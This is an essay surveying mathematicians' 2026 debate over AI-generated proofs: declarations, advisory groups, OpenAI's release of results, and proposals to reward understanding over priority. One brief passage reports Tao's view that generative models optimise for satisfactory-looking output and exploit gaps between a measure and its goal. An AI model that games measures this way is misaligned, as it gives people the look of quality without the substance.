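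More than 7,200 people had signed within five days, and nearly 8,000 had by 22 September. That is well over twice the number who had signed the Leiden text by July. The Navier–Stokes news must explain some of the difference. It is also easier to agree with a complaint than with 23 recommendations on subjects from copyright to computing infrastructure.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, says the Fields medallists' argument left him "completely dissatisfied". Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who wrote the other response, thinks their objections "will not age well". Doğan finds it obvious that corporations and mathematicians have different goals ("Well, of course"). He agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities and journals have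 rewarded results for decades. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. He thinks the twenty-five medallists wasted a chance to press for new reward systems.

Doğan is right that the declaration contains no programme, but OpenAI reacted to it within ten days. The Leiden text gave far more detailed advice and had no comparable effect on a company that summer.

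### Why Gowers signed neither

Gowers attended the Leiden workshop and agrees with much of both texts, but he signed neither. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with his attempt, at about the age of 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He started with cubes, where the theorem implies that the gap between two neighbouring cubes is never a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61, and the gaps between those gaps are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He found that repeatedly taking differences of successive $n$th powers always leads to the constant $n!$, which is 6 for cubes. This did not help him prove the theorem, but when he later met difference sequences in class, he understood them much better because he had discovered them himself. He therefore accepts the medallists' claim that people learn from working on a problem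 even if they never solve it.

Gowers disagrees with the medallists' view that understanding is "the primary goal". His essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, written a quarter of a century ago, described a spectrum of mathematicians. Some mainly want to solve problems and value concepts because they help them do it, while others mainly want to understand and work on problems because it teaches them something. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along the spectrum, and he does not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament is somehow wrong. He says he does not want to lead an opposing camp. He also says that OpenAI has given him free and early access to models but has never paid him.

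Gowers partly answers his own objection. He suspects that most of the signatories care less about individuals' motivations than about the understanding that mathematicians build collectively. Problem-solvers depend on that understanding too, because they use other people's ideas to solve problems. Gowers's objection also doesn't address the complaints about rushed announcements and missing citations.

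A problem-solver's motive affects how much protection he should want. A mathematician who mainly wants to know the answer gains when a machine finds it, but one who wants to find it himself loses. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers says that on two occasions a GPT model solved in one attempt a problem he had thought hard about with younger collaborators. He felt as if someone had pulled the rug out from under him, but he was also quite pleased to see the problems solved.

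In that July post, he goes through the Leiden text point by point. He agrees with almost all the recommendations to individuals and has doubts about a few others.

- He isn't sure what it means to affirm that authorship is human. People explained the unit distance proof wonderfully well, and the model relied on deep human mathematics, but nobody has credited the solution itself to a person, and he doesn't think anyone should.
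- He thinks that letting authors opt out of training data in their publishing agreements would achieve little, because almost every paper is on arXiv first. He also asks which right training violates, since authors are delighted when human mathematicians learn from their papers.
- He doesn't want to insist on peer-reviewed journals. If a flood of AI-generated papers made the current system unsustainable, he would count that as a benefit, provided that something else kept the literature organised.

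The training argument doesn't fully answer Ochigame's objection, which is about purpose. An author may be happy to teach a colleague but not want to help build a commercial product that might have military uses.

Gowers also doubts that mathematicians should fight to keep results attached to the people who proved them. He points out that astronomers manage well although stars aren't named after them. He worries much more about losing the people who understand the subject. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician but leaves the literature intact, and thinks it would take decades to revive the tradition. AI might have the same effect if people no longer have a reason to spend years becoming experts. He therefore firmly supports the fifth Leiden value but has doubts about the second.

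### Bachman's objection

David Bachman, a professor of mathematics and data science, separates the values from the customs more sharply. In his blog essay *The Leiden Declaration* (2026), he says that the working group describes most mathematicians' values well but that its recommendations mostly protect their culture.

Bachman's best example is citation. By custom, mathematicians cite the papers a proof depends on directly, but not everything those papers relied on. As AI-generated proofs multiply and build on each other, the human work underneath them will be more and more steps removed from the papers people cite. Better-behaved models would not prevent this, because the custom itself causes it. Bachman sees a choice here between credit for individuals and progress for everyone, and suggests that progress may require some loss of credit. He reads the advice to consider accepting a delay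 in results as an explicit choice of credit over progress.

He also asks what mathematicians should do when there is no human-readable proof to wait for. In June he imagined that the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be 10 billion lines long, so a machine could verify it but no person could read it in a lifetime. The proof that Alpöge and Claude released five months later is far shorter, but it raises the same question, and the Leiden text gives little guidance on it.

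The working group has partial answers. It asks authors to say when they cannot trace an idea properly, which at least shows readers where credit is missing. Requiring a human to describe the central arguments would slow the use of proofs that nobody understands. But the group only suggests that societies might require this, and does not say what should happen if nobody can write the description.

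The phrase "culture more than values" is also too strong. A mathematician who discloses her tools and checks her sources protects the openness and reliability of proofs, which Bachman himself values. The phrase fits the recommendations on human authorship and peer-reviewed journals much better, and Gowers also has doubts about those. Bachman would rather mathematicians put their effort into new forms of recognition and new standards for publication and tenure.

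### How the companies responded

On 10 September, the day before the medallists' declaration, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after criticism from researchers there (Сизов, 2026, *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*). The clearest response from a company came after the declaration, when OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they decided to form an independent group (AGMAI) instead and invited others to join. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* names its nine members, who include Gowers, Srivastava, Edward Witten and Ulrike Tillmann, the IMU vice-president who had spoken for the union when it endorsed the Leiden text. The group is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members are unpaid, publish their advice, and have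 no power over any company's decisions.

Martin Hairer joined as well. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) concedes that the companies can ignore the group and will try to turn whatever it says into publicity. But he had signed the medallists' declaration, which demanded that companies address the problem, and thought it would be hypocritical to refuse when one of them asked how. He also thought a refusal would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". Jerome Buzzi commented that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had been at all interested.

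The group had an urgent first task. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that a model which had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not give the details, so mathematicians did not know which problems had been resolved. AGMAI asked the community how to release the results responsibly and received over 600 replies.

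AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rest is advice for companies that do it anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, they should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands it yet, the company should search the literature for related ideas, produce a readable version and publish details of how its model found the proof. The company should also pay for the work of understanding the result, with existing non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money.

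A week later OpenAI released its 372 results. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. The comparison below uses figures from Leech and colleagues to show how far OpenAI met AGMAI's requests.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
| --- | --- |
| No testing of advanced problems on closed models | Released results from an internal model |
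| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with procedures for revisions, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Supplied both for ten results |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | Reported about 4,000 attempts, so roughly nine in ten failed |

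This improves on announcing more than 100 solutions without details. The number of failures is especially useful, because mathematicians can learn little from a list of successes alone about how hard their subject is for the model. OpenAI also promised better citations and exposition in future releases. But it gave prompts for fewer than 3% of the results, though it could easily have supplied them all.

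The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) gave OpenAI no credit for any of this. It said the company had claimed legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring the group's central request, which was to stop. Hairer had expected something like this when he joined.

The dissenters would still object if OpenAI moved from partial to full compliance. It could publish every prompt, cite every source and formalise every proof without slowing down, and a well-documented theorem would raise its standing at least as much as a badly documented one. Such rules can make AI-generated mathematics easier to check and learn from, but they don't address the objection that companies should not be producing it.

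## The case for rebuilding the profession around understanding

Rules about disclosure and release don't change how the profession rewards people. Under the Leiden recommendations, or AGMAI's, the first person to prove a theorem still gets the credit. A young mathematician who wants a job still has to prove something new, now in competition with systems that can attempt thousands of problems at a time. A third group of mathematicians thinks that people will lose this competition and should stop organising their careers around it. They want universities, journals and prizes to reward people for understanding mathematics and for helping others understand it. Thurston asked for much the same in 1994, but hiring committees went on counting theorems. His successors have a stronger case, because committees can now infer less about people from the theorems they publish.

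### What solving problems was for

Terence Tao gave this view its best-known form in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July, which he wrote up the following month as *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Tao (2026) set aside the question that had dominated the debate, how good AI would get, and turned it into a template: at some point soon, some AI tools, at some expense and with some supervision, will accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success and at some level of quality. Each "some" is a blank, and each way of filling in the blanks gives a different conjecture about AI.

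Tao's Working Hypothesis is that, reasonably soon, AI tools will be able to do a reasonable fraction of the tasks in mathematical research, with "reasonable levels of success, quality, supervision, and cost". He leaves "reasonable" vague because his argument doesn't depend on its exact meaning. He asks readers only to assume the hypothesis, whether or not they believe or like it. The evidence for it was already good in August. In the second round of First Proof, four AI systems tried ten unpublished research problems, and referees passed at least one solution to seven of them, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. After the autumn's results, few people would still consider it only a hypothesis.

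He then asks what mathematicians are trying to achieve, including the goals they pursue without saying so. His partial list includes solving problems and building theories, but also understanding the world, training successors, sustaining a community and making things of lasting beauty. In the past these goals advanced together. People often solved hard problems by inventing new techniques. A community would form around a technique, teach it to students and write textbooks about it, and sometimes it turned out to have applications. Mathematicians could count solved problems and trust that the other goals would follow.

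Tao expects that to stop, and cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The law comes from an observation about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Tao thinks AI makes the problem worse for two reasons. Generative models optimise for output that looks satisfactory, so they easily exploit any gap between a measure and what it was supposed to track. The companies that build them also earn money and attention from achievements that are easy to quote. The first reason needs some adjustment for formal proofs, since a proof that passes Lean's checks doesn't merely look right. But it can be right and still teach nobody anything, and this is the gap he cares about.

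To show how much the old shorthand left out, he starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and amends it each time it fails, ending with five stages.

1. Somebody finds a proof. If this were enough, mathematicians would welcome the steady stream of false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that arrives by email.
2. Somebody verifies it. Dozens of AI-generated proofs already sit on a website that collects Erdős's problems. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for them.
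3. Somebody writes it up so that others can follow. Tao warns that a proof can read too smoothly. Human authors give away where they struggled, with an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and the reader knows to slow down there.
4. Other mathematicians digest the proof and use it in their own work. Authors can help by describing their false starts, but they can't do this stage themselves.
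5. The result enters the textbooks, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof". He calls this canonicalisation, and thinks it the slowest and most valuable stage. AI models learned their mathematics from its products.

Only the first stage was an explicit goal. AI has sped up the first two stages most, so proofs will pile up waiting for the other three, a condition Tao calls "proof indigestion". Current practices for journals, priority and hiring developed when proofs were scarce, and he doubts that they will work well when proofs are abundant. He wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and canonicalisation. His rule of thumb is stricter than anything in the Leiden text. If the authors can't give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on a result, with proper attribution, they shouldn't publish it, and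 mathematicians should regard the proof as incomplete even if a computer has verified it. The 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann hypothesis would have trouble meeting this standard. Under his rule, mathematicians would know that the hypothesis is true but still consider its proof incomplete, which describes the situation fairly well.

An appendix lists seven existing projects as examples of the new ways of working he has in mind. Mathlib and the journal *Mathematical Discourse*, which publishes peer-reviewed videos of research talks, help people absorb what others have proved. The Erdős problems site and a database of constants from optimisation problems keep track of questions and results. The Palomar registry collects formal proofs, First Proof tests AI systems, and the SAIR Foundation runs mathematics competitions. Five of the seven therefore mostly serve the early stages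 of his pipeline, while the stages he values most have the least infrastructure.

### Why a theorem used to be good evidence

Tao borrows the phrase "theorem economy" from *The fall of the theorem economy*, an essay David Bessis published in April. Bessis explains why counting theorems worked so well for so long, starting with his own career. He made his name by proving the $K(\pi,1)$ conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem that connects symmetry with topology. The proof depended on a definition from a separate preprint that he never submitted to a journal. He now thinks the definition was the better piece of mathematics, and calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definition. The same preprint contains a theorem he ranks as his second best, whose proof takes only a few pages once the definitions are in place. The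 hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a language in which it was easy to say.

According to Bessis, mathematicians know this about their work, but they also keep an honour code under which definitions earn no credit, exposition counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. The code lasted because it was an accurate way to judge people and left little room for favouritism. Humans are so bad at proving theorems that they could only prove a really hard one by building new concepts and working with them until they became second nature, so a solved conjecture was reliable evidence of a new idea. Trying to solve conjectures also helped mathematicians find those ideas. Bessis quotes Scholze, who cares most about definitions but says that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought, because it takes a good problem to show where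 a new concept is missing.

AI can prove theorems without supplying the concept, and one of the two ways Bessis describes draws on what he calls the Overhang, the value already in the literature for anyone who notices that a concept from one field solves a problem in another. Bessis himself found that the invention he was proudest of was essentially the same as a construction from algebraic K-theory, a distant branch of mathematics. A mathematician might read a few hundred papers in a career, out of millions, so a model trained on all of them is in a very good position to make such connections first.

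AI can also produce a proof that nobody can read. In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, began working with Maryna Viazovska to formalise her Fields Medal-winning proof of the best way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. A company called Math Inc. joined the effort, went quiet, and early this year finished the formal proof with its own AI agent. The result ran to about 200,000 lines, in a form that Mathlib's maintainers could not use. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team wanted to formalise the proof to understand it better and to create good libraries, but the company had now taken the credit for finishing.

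*Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of the same events. Jeremy Avigad directs a US institute that promotes computer reasoning in mathematics, and Hariharan, now a doctoral student at his university, came to his office looking pale after hearing the news. By 3 March the company had agreed to credit the team properly and promised to help bring the code up to standard, and Avigad was cautiously optimistic. Seven weeks later Bessis described the code as an orphan. The accounts don't really conflict, since Avigad was reporting a promise. But the team depended on the goodwill of the company that beat it to get its work finished, which is a good argument for paying people to do that work.

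Bessis also described a "nuclear scenario" in which, within a year, an AI company spends a few billion dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and produces a Lean proof of two million lines. Mathematicians object that nobody can understand it, and everyone else takes them for sore losers. He didn't expect exactly this to happen, but it took seven months, and the proof was more than eight times as long as in his scenario. He advised mathematicians to say beforehand whatever they would want to say afterwards. He also proposed a Mathematical Intelligence Scale, like the levels for self-driving cars, so that a press release would have to report that a model had solved some problems and reached, say, level 3 out of 10.

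Bessis was less accurate about difficulty. He wrote that an ocean lay between the first First Proof problems and a serious paper, and another between a serious paper and a breakthrough, but models had crossed both by the summer. His main argument still holds, because it gets stronger the more a machine can prove without anybody learning from it. But the progress undermines any plan that relies on machines staying bad at the rest of mathematics. Bessis thinks they will probably surpass people at concepts too one day, and his case would then rest on the claim that people will still want to understand the world.

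In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk at a summit held by OpenAI, the number theorist Daniel Litt (2026) imagines that if the profession's rewards don't change, progress stalls even though AI has become superhuman at mathematics. He presents this as a story about current trends, some of which are already visible. Three groups found very similar proofs of a conjecture by Uriel Feige at almost the same time, and two of them disclosed that an AI had found theirs. Under the present rules, the best way to build a career is to play "the slot machine for conjectures", which means asking a model to choose open problems, try them all and write up the ones that work. Hardly anybody reads the papers, sometimes not even the author. Several colleagues have told Litt that they no longer discuss unfinished work, because a model can reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas.

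Ethan Sussman, a postdoc at Northwestern University, makes the point more bluntly in *Only Anatevka* (2026). He quotes the open letter against the Caltech Mathathon, whose signatories worried that mathematicians might be "forced to abruptly abort" projects when an AI proves the same result, whatever extra insight their own approach would have brought. "Forced by whom?" he asked. No company can make anyone drop a project. Mathematicians do so because their own profession gives little credit for a second proof, even one that explains more than the first. Sussman thinks they are blaming AI companies for something they ought to fix themselves. He is right about this example, but his point doesn't address the complaints about missing citations or about what the companies are building.

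### What would replace ownership

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT have the fullest plan for a profession that is no longer organized around priority. They begin with what mathematics does for people, which is discovering fundamental truths, forming part of human culture, providing tools for applications, and developing people's ability to think analytically. Only the discovery of truths has much to do with who proved a result first. They call the present arrangement an ownership culture, in which people compete for priority and use lasting claims on theorems to get jobs and prizes. They argue that individual credit loses much of its meaning if AI does most of the hard work, and they don't much mind, since clashing egos have caused a lot of trouble.

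They replace ownership with what they call intellectual agency: broad and deep knowledge, real understanding, sound judgement, an independent sense of direction, and the ability to explain. They argue that a theorem proved with heavy AI help should count the same as one proved without it, because a committee should judge the mathematician. They apply the idea to hiring, repairing the literature and graduate study.

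Mark Braverman of Princeton agrees about agency but keeps the word "ownership". In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects to asking what will happen to mathematics, because the question turns mathematicians into spectators. He would rather they ask what they want to happen. Scott Aaronson, who published the essay on his blog, introduced its theme as a last stronghold for human mathematicians, deciding which mathematics is interesting. But OpenAI also chose thousands of problems before its October release. Mathematicians can call those the wrong problems, but that will matter only if others still want their opinion.

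All this assumes that somebody will keep paying mathematicians, and Etingof and Gerovitch give many reasons to expect it. People will still have to formulate and prioritise questions, explain mathematics to the public, and apply it, including to AI safety. Students will want human teachers, and universities change slowly. Donors have endowed mathematics posts that universities generally can't use for anything else. Mathematicians who leave academia have always found good jobs.

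Some of these reasons are much stronger than others. Endowments and the slow pace of change at universities explain why jobs may last for a while, but they don't show that anyone needs mathematicians. The point about formulating questions is also weak, since Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI may become better at that too. Their best argument compares mathematics with a fire department. Nobody can predict what expertise a society will need, and expertise takes years to build and is lost without use, so a society that waits for the emergency will be too late. They call the mathematical community an intellectual reserve. The comparison supports having such a reserve but doesn't establish how large it should be, and it could be a good deal smaller than today's profession.

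Avigad is more worried about money. Many university mathematicians owe their jobs to courses for engineers, business students and computer scientists. Students can already do the usual homework with AI, and if mathematicians don't teach engineers to solve problems with it, engineering departments won't need the courses. He doesn't expect a sudden collapse, but thinks that once mathematics loses support, it will be hard to regain. The survival of professional chess doesn't reassure him, because schools don't make every child play chess from kindergarten onwards and few people earn a living as chess tutors.

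### What to reward if machines can do everything

Avigad (2026) wrote his second essay, *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, in August, partly in reaction to Tao's lecture. He dislikes the suggestion that "AI for mathematics" means getting AI to prove theorems, and the concession that mathematicians must now search for "a meaningful residue" of their subject. He thinks competing with AI makes no more sense than racing a car or out-shouting a telephone. AI companies have spent billions on language models that prove theorems, and the publicity has overshadowed other uses of computers that he finds more promising, such as detecting patterns in mathematical data, searching for unusual objects and solving the equations of physics numerically. He wants mathematicians to invent such methods as well as use them.

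This is a little unfair to Tao, who offers problem solving only as a first case study and says theory building is at least as important. But Avigad has a point, because people in Tao's pipeline spend most of their time on proofs that machines have produced, and that work is not attractive to somebody who likes to explore.

Avigad also thinks the main danger lies outside the profession. If scientists and businesses stop needing mathematics to understand what they are doing, because they can ask a model instead, mathematics loses much of its purpose, however well mathematicians understand each other. He is concerned about a different neglected group, the many young mathematicians who learned to write formal libraries or train neural networks. They published in computer science because mathematics journals had no place for the work, then found that those publications counted for nothing when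 they applied for mathematics jobs. Many left, and rewarding exposition would do little for them.

Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, disagrees with the others about timing. He thinks it unwise to reward people for what AI still does badly, such as building theories, asking questions or explaining, because models improve much faster than universities change. The events of 2026 support him. Avigad (2026), who had followed the subject as closely as almost anyone, recalls in *The Future of Mathematics*, a set of slides from November, that as late as January he was telling audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics.

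Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, wants committees to act quickly anyway. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) asks them to name in this season's job advertisements the activities they expect to stay valuable as AI improves, and then to give those activities real weight. This requires the sort of forecast that Litt distrusts. But Harlev's request is partly about honesty towards applicants, who need to know what a committee will look for, and committees can correct a wrong guess the following year.

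Litt proposes planning for the extreme case. He first imagines a computer, or a monkey, that lists every consequence of the axioms. Nobody would mourn mathematics because of it, which shows that proving theorems was never the whole aim. He then imagines a machine that understands its results, writes beautiful expositions, knows what people find interesting and asks deep questions of its own. He still sees a need for human mathematicians, because the machine's answers would not by themselves give people understanding, and the more answers it gave, the more there would be to understand.

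This version of the argument doesn't depend on any weakness in the machines. It has to work that way because, as *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) notes, mathematicians already report chatbots that explain some papers better than their authors do. Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to act as interpreters of AI results, but a very good machine interpreter would threaten that job much as a machine prover threatens the job of proving theorems. It would not threaten understanding as a goal, any more than a good textbook does. But not everyone who seeks understanding needs a salary, and Litt's thought experiment shows only that people would have something worthwhile to do. The reason to pay them has to come from the earlier fire department argument.

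### Can anyone measure understanding?

Theorems worked well as a measure of mathematicians' work because strangers could check and compare them. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Benjamin Collas (2026), a mathematician in Kyoto, calls theorems, proofs and refutations the countable part of mathematics, and says that they were always its residue and never its product. If he is right, mathematicians used the residue as a measure because they could count it, and they can't expect the product to be as easy to measure.

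Reformers have proposed several replacements. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests asking what a person has helped the mathematical community understand. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) credits Gowers with a similar proposal, made in July, to honour the people who explain and integrate machine results above those who generate them. Tao's talk test is whether the authors can explain a result at all. Weinreich, a dissenter, has the most detailed scheme. He proposes that any mathematician who shows an authoritative understanding of a paper, of the kind readers now expect from its author, could claim to be its co-owner, even years after publication. Journals would decide what counts as showing that understanding, and a good paper might collect hundreds of co-owners.

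Weinreich admits that this would take immense amounts of time, since explaining one paper in full to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course, though he thinks it sounds like fun. Anything written, including an exposition, now has the same weakness as a theorem, because a model may have produced it. If committees start to reward expositions, they will get a great many of them, and Goodhart's law will apply to this measure too. A live conversation is much harder to fake, but somebody qualified has to sit through it and judge it. The honour code, as Bessis describes it, protected mathematics from complacency and nepotism because it left little to judgement. A profession that hires on conversation gives up part of that protection, and candidates whom nobody on the committee has met would probably suffer most.

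Committees can find out whether a person understands something, but they can't rank a thousand people by how much they understand, as they once roughly could by their theorems. Assessing understanding therefore helps them choose among six people on a shortlist, but is much less useful for drawing up the shortlist. In the reformers' defence, counting theorems has lost its accuracy too, because a count made in 2027 may mainly reflect who ran a model most often.

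Prestige is a separate problem. Weinreich doubts that the credit for a proof will pass to the people who verify it, because checking a flood of AI-generated papers "doesn't sound prestigious. It sounds boring." Checking correctness may be boring, and Lean can take over much of it, though Tao mostly wants mathematicians to get credit for digesting and canonicalising proofs. The profession has always had people who did that work well, but it hasn't rewarded them much. When a reader objected that the mathematicians they knew didn't follow any such honour code, Bessis replied that many colleagues value teaching and exposition but still give priority to theorems when they hire, and that there are almost no large prizes or prestigious careers for anything else.

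Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says that academic incentives "must change" as the relative value of different kinds of work shifts. It came out of a two-day meeting in October of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. The report urges departments to act at once on the suggestions about review and hiring that they can already carry out, but concedes that many of the changes may increase staff workloads for a while. Departments are not required to follow its recommendations.

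### Mathematicians who want to solve problems

Litt thinks it has become clear that mathematicians don't agree about their goals. He writes that some want answers, while others regard mathematics as play or poetry. This is why Gowers, a problem-solver by temperament, would not sign the medallists' declaration. A profession that rewards understanding would suit him less than people who mainly want to understand.

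Avigad writes that problem-solvers could lose what keeps people in mathematics, the hours when they get lost in a problem, in the shower or on the drive to work. It is hard to keep struggling with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds. Weinreich argues that the whole profession is built on this kind of struggle, whatever people say about results. Mathematicians are invited to speak about whatever they proved last, important or not. They often avoid competing over the most important problems, and they prize a very hard one partly because it keeps so many people busy. He compares them to athletes, whose job is to play well more than to win.

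If being first mattered less, as the reformers propose, a mathematician could spend three years finding her own proof of a theorem that a machine had already settled, and get credit for whatever her proof explained. Sussman's aborted projects could continue. Etingof and Gerovitch add that problems will not run out, because no finite library of results can cover all of mathematics. They also want to keep problem solving as a way to train people, though they expect it to decline as professional output.

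But under their rules a committee would value her proof no more than that of a colleague who got his from a model in an afternoon and then spent a month mastering it. She would have had the pleasure of the search, but he would have time for 30 more papers. If she mainly wanted to understand the theorem, she might well take his route herself. If she wanted to solve it herself, under the plan she would have to do so in her own time. This could also hurt mathematicians who build concepts. If Scholze is right that hard problems show where a new concept is missing, they need colleagues stubborn enough to keep working on those problems until they get stuck.

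## The case for putting mathematical progress first

Some mathematicians would rather have a machine's proof, even if it means losing the chance to search for one themselves. They expect as much change in the profession as the reformers do, and several of them also want it to value explanation more. But they judge AI mainly by what it adds to public knowledge, and they don't think mathematicians should hold back discoveries to protect a way of working.

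### Juhász on the public good

András Juhász, a topologist at Oxford, puts this view most directly in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He admits that he too fears for his job, but thinks many recent statements confuse that fear with a claim about what research is for. He worked with researchers at DeepMind, an AI company, on a 2021 paper in *Nature* that used machine learning to find an unexpected relationship between two ways of describing knots.

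Juhász asks what could justify ruling out a route to a discovery that would benefit the public. He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure in a few weeks with AI, but who say that what really matters is running the experiments themselves and the understanding they gain that way. Nobody would accept this. Keeping AI away from certain mathematical problems likewise works against the public good if solving them would benefit the public. If it wouldn't, mathematicians have to explain why anyone should pay them to try. Juhász thinks the problems are important, and notes that researchers have applied partial differential equations and other advanced mathematics to detecting and treating cancer.

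He calls a ban a form of Luddism, and compares its supporters to a coachman who sees the first cars and argues that the point of travel was always the scenery. He doesn't think the case for a ban is stronger if mathematics is more an art than a science. He argues that art should enrich society as a whole, and that people can still value human proofs as they value handmade goods.

The choice Juhász offers leaves out the possibility that a problem can matter mostly because of the work people do on it. Tao takes this view in a passage that Matt Baker quotes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. Mathematicians usually pose a problem because they know from experience that attempts to solve it will develop the field. If an AI solves it too early, without showing how, Tao thinks the result can be "a net negative for the progress of mathematics as a whole".

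Juhász replies that most solved problems lead to deeper questions, and that this will now happen faster. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture supports him, since people soon explained it well and sharpened it. But he is thinking of proofs that people can read and check, unlike the 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann hypothesis. Someone given that proof learns that the hypothesis is true and little else.

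In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, Gans (2026) looks at the same loss from outside the field. When he was at university in the 1980s, he often went to the library for one book and found a more interesting one beside it on the shelf. Online search ended this, and readers adapted. The comparison illustrates how people can lose a treasured way of discovering things and still be better off, but it is limited because someone who searches online still gets a book they can read.

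The cancer comparison also has the weakness that Goh's doctor example brought out, since waiting for a theorem in pure mathematics usually harms nobody. Another difference is that a cure works whether or not anyone understands it.

The argument works well against a permanent ban on AI, which Juhász opposes, but much less well against AGMAI's request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. A company that agreed would not close off any route to a discovery, because everyone could try the problem once the company released the model.

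### Nguyen's precedents

Timothy Nguyen, the Google DeepMind researcher who replied to the Fields medallists, agrees with them that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. In his response, published by Proofs and Prompts, he argues that the standards for understanding, and even for a valid proof, have changed many times. Geometric constructions came first, then symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects AI to bring another such change.

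The classification of finite simple groups is a good precedent in one way. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and about a hundred mathematicians worked for decades to list them all. Daniel Gorenstein declared the proof complete in the early 1980s, but a large gap remained until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004 with another 1,200 pages. Other mathematicians used the theorem in the meantime, so Nguyen is right that the profession has built on a proof that nobody had fully absorbed.

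But every part of that proof had an author who understood it and could answer questions about it. Specialists knew where the gap was and what it would take to close it. They also wanted to improve the proof, and Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to rewrite it in a series of books, a project that continued after Gorenstein's death.

In the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem, Appel and Haken's strategy was to list configurations such that every map must contain at least one, then show that none could appear in a smallest counterexample. A student can learn this strategy in an afternoon. Appel and Haken needed a computer because the list was so long, and a later team cut it to 633 configurations. The precedent shows that mathematicians will accept casework that nobody has done by hand, but that doesn't mean they will accept a proof when the machine also supplied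 the strategy and nobody has yet worked out what it was.

Nguyen's more original argument is that understanding is always selective. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood, so a machine's verified theorem adds to their tools. It may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, and he thinks this could help, because people would have to decide what is worth understanding.

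The Riemann hypothesis shows how much a theorem can be worth before anyone understands its proof. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to $x$ differs from a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, by less than

$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

for every $x \geq 2657$. For a million, that is an error of at most about 550 in a count of 78,498. Mathematicians have published a great many results that start by assuming the hypothesis, and its proof turned them all into theorems overnight.

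Nguyen also says that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury", and gives the example of longitude. Finding it at sea once took enormous intellectual effort, but now anyone can get it from a satellite receiver, and nobody mourns the change. The comparison works when people only want the answer, as with Schoenfeld's bound and many questions from engineers. It doesn't work for most problems in pure mathematics, if Tao is right about why people pose them. And engineers understand thoroughly how satellite navigation works, even if sailors don't.

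### The mood in Philadelphia

In July 2026, most mathematicians who liked AI did not think they had to choose between progress and their jobs. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports interviews with more than 20 people at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors. Many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future, which surprised the interviewer.

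The mathematicians interviewed most often used AI to learn techniques from unfamiliar fields. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, said he used to have to read "a giant textbook for 500 pages" without knowing whether it would help. AI now points him to the results he needs, and he feels more motivated to read them. He was the heaviest user the interviewer met, paying $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex, but he still chose the project and the methods himself and told the model which papers to read. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez used ChatGPT to construct a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, with properties he needed for part of a larger project. He said it would have been very hard to find otherwise.

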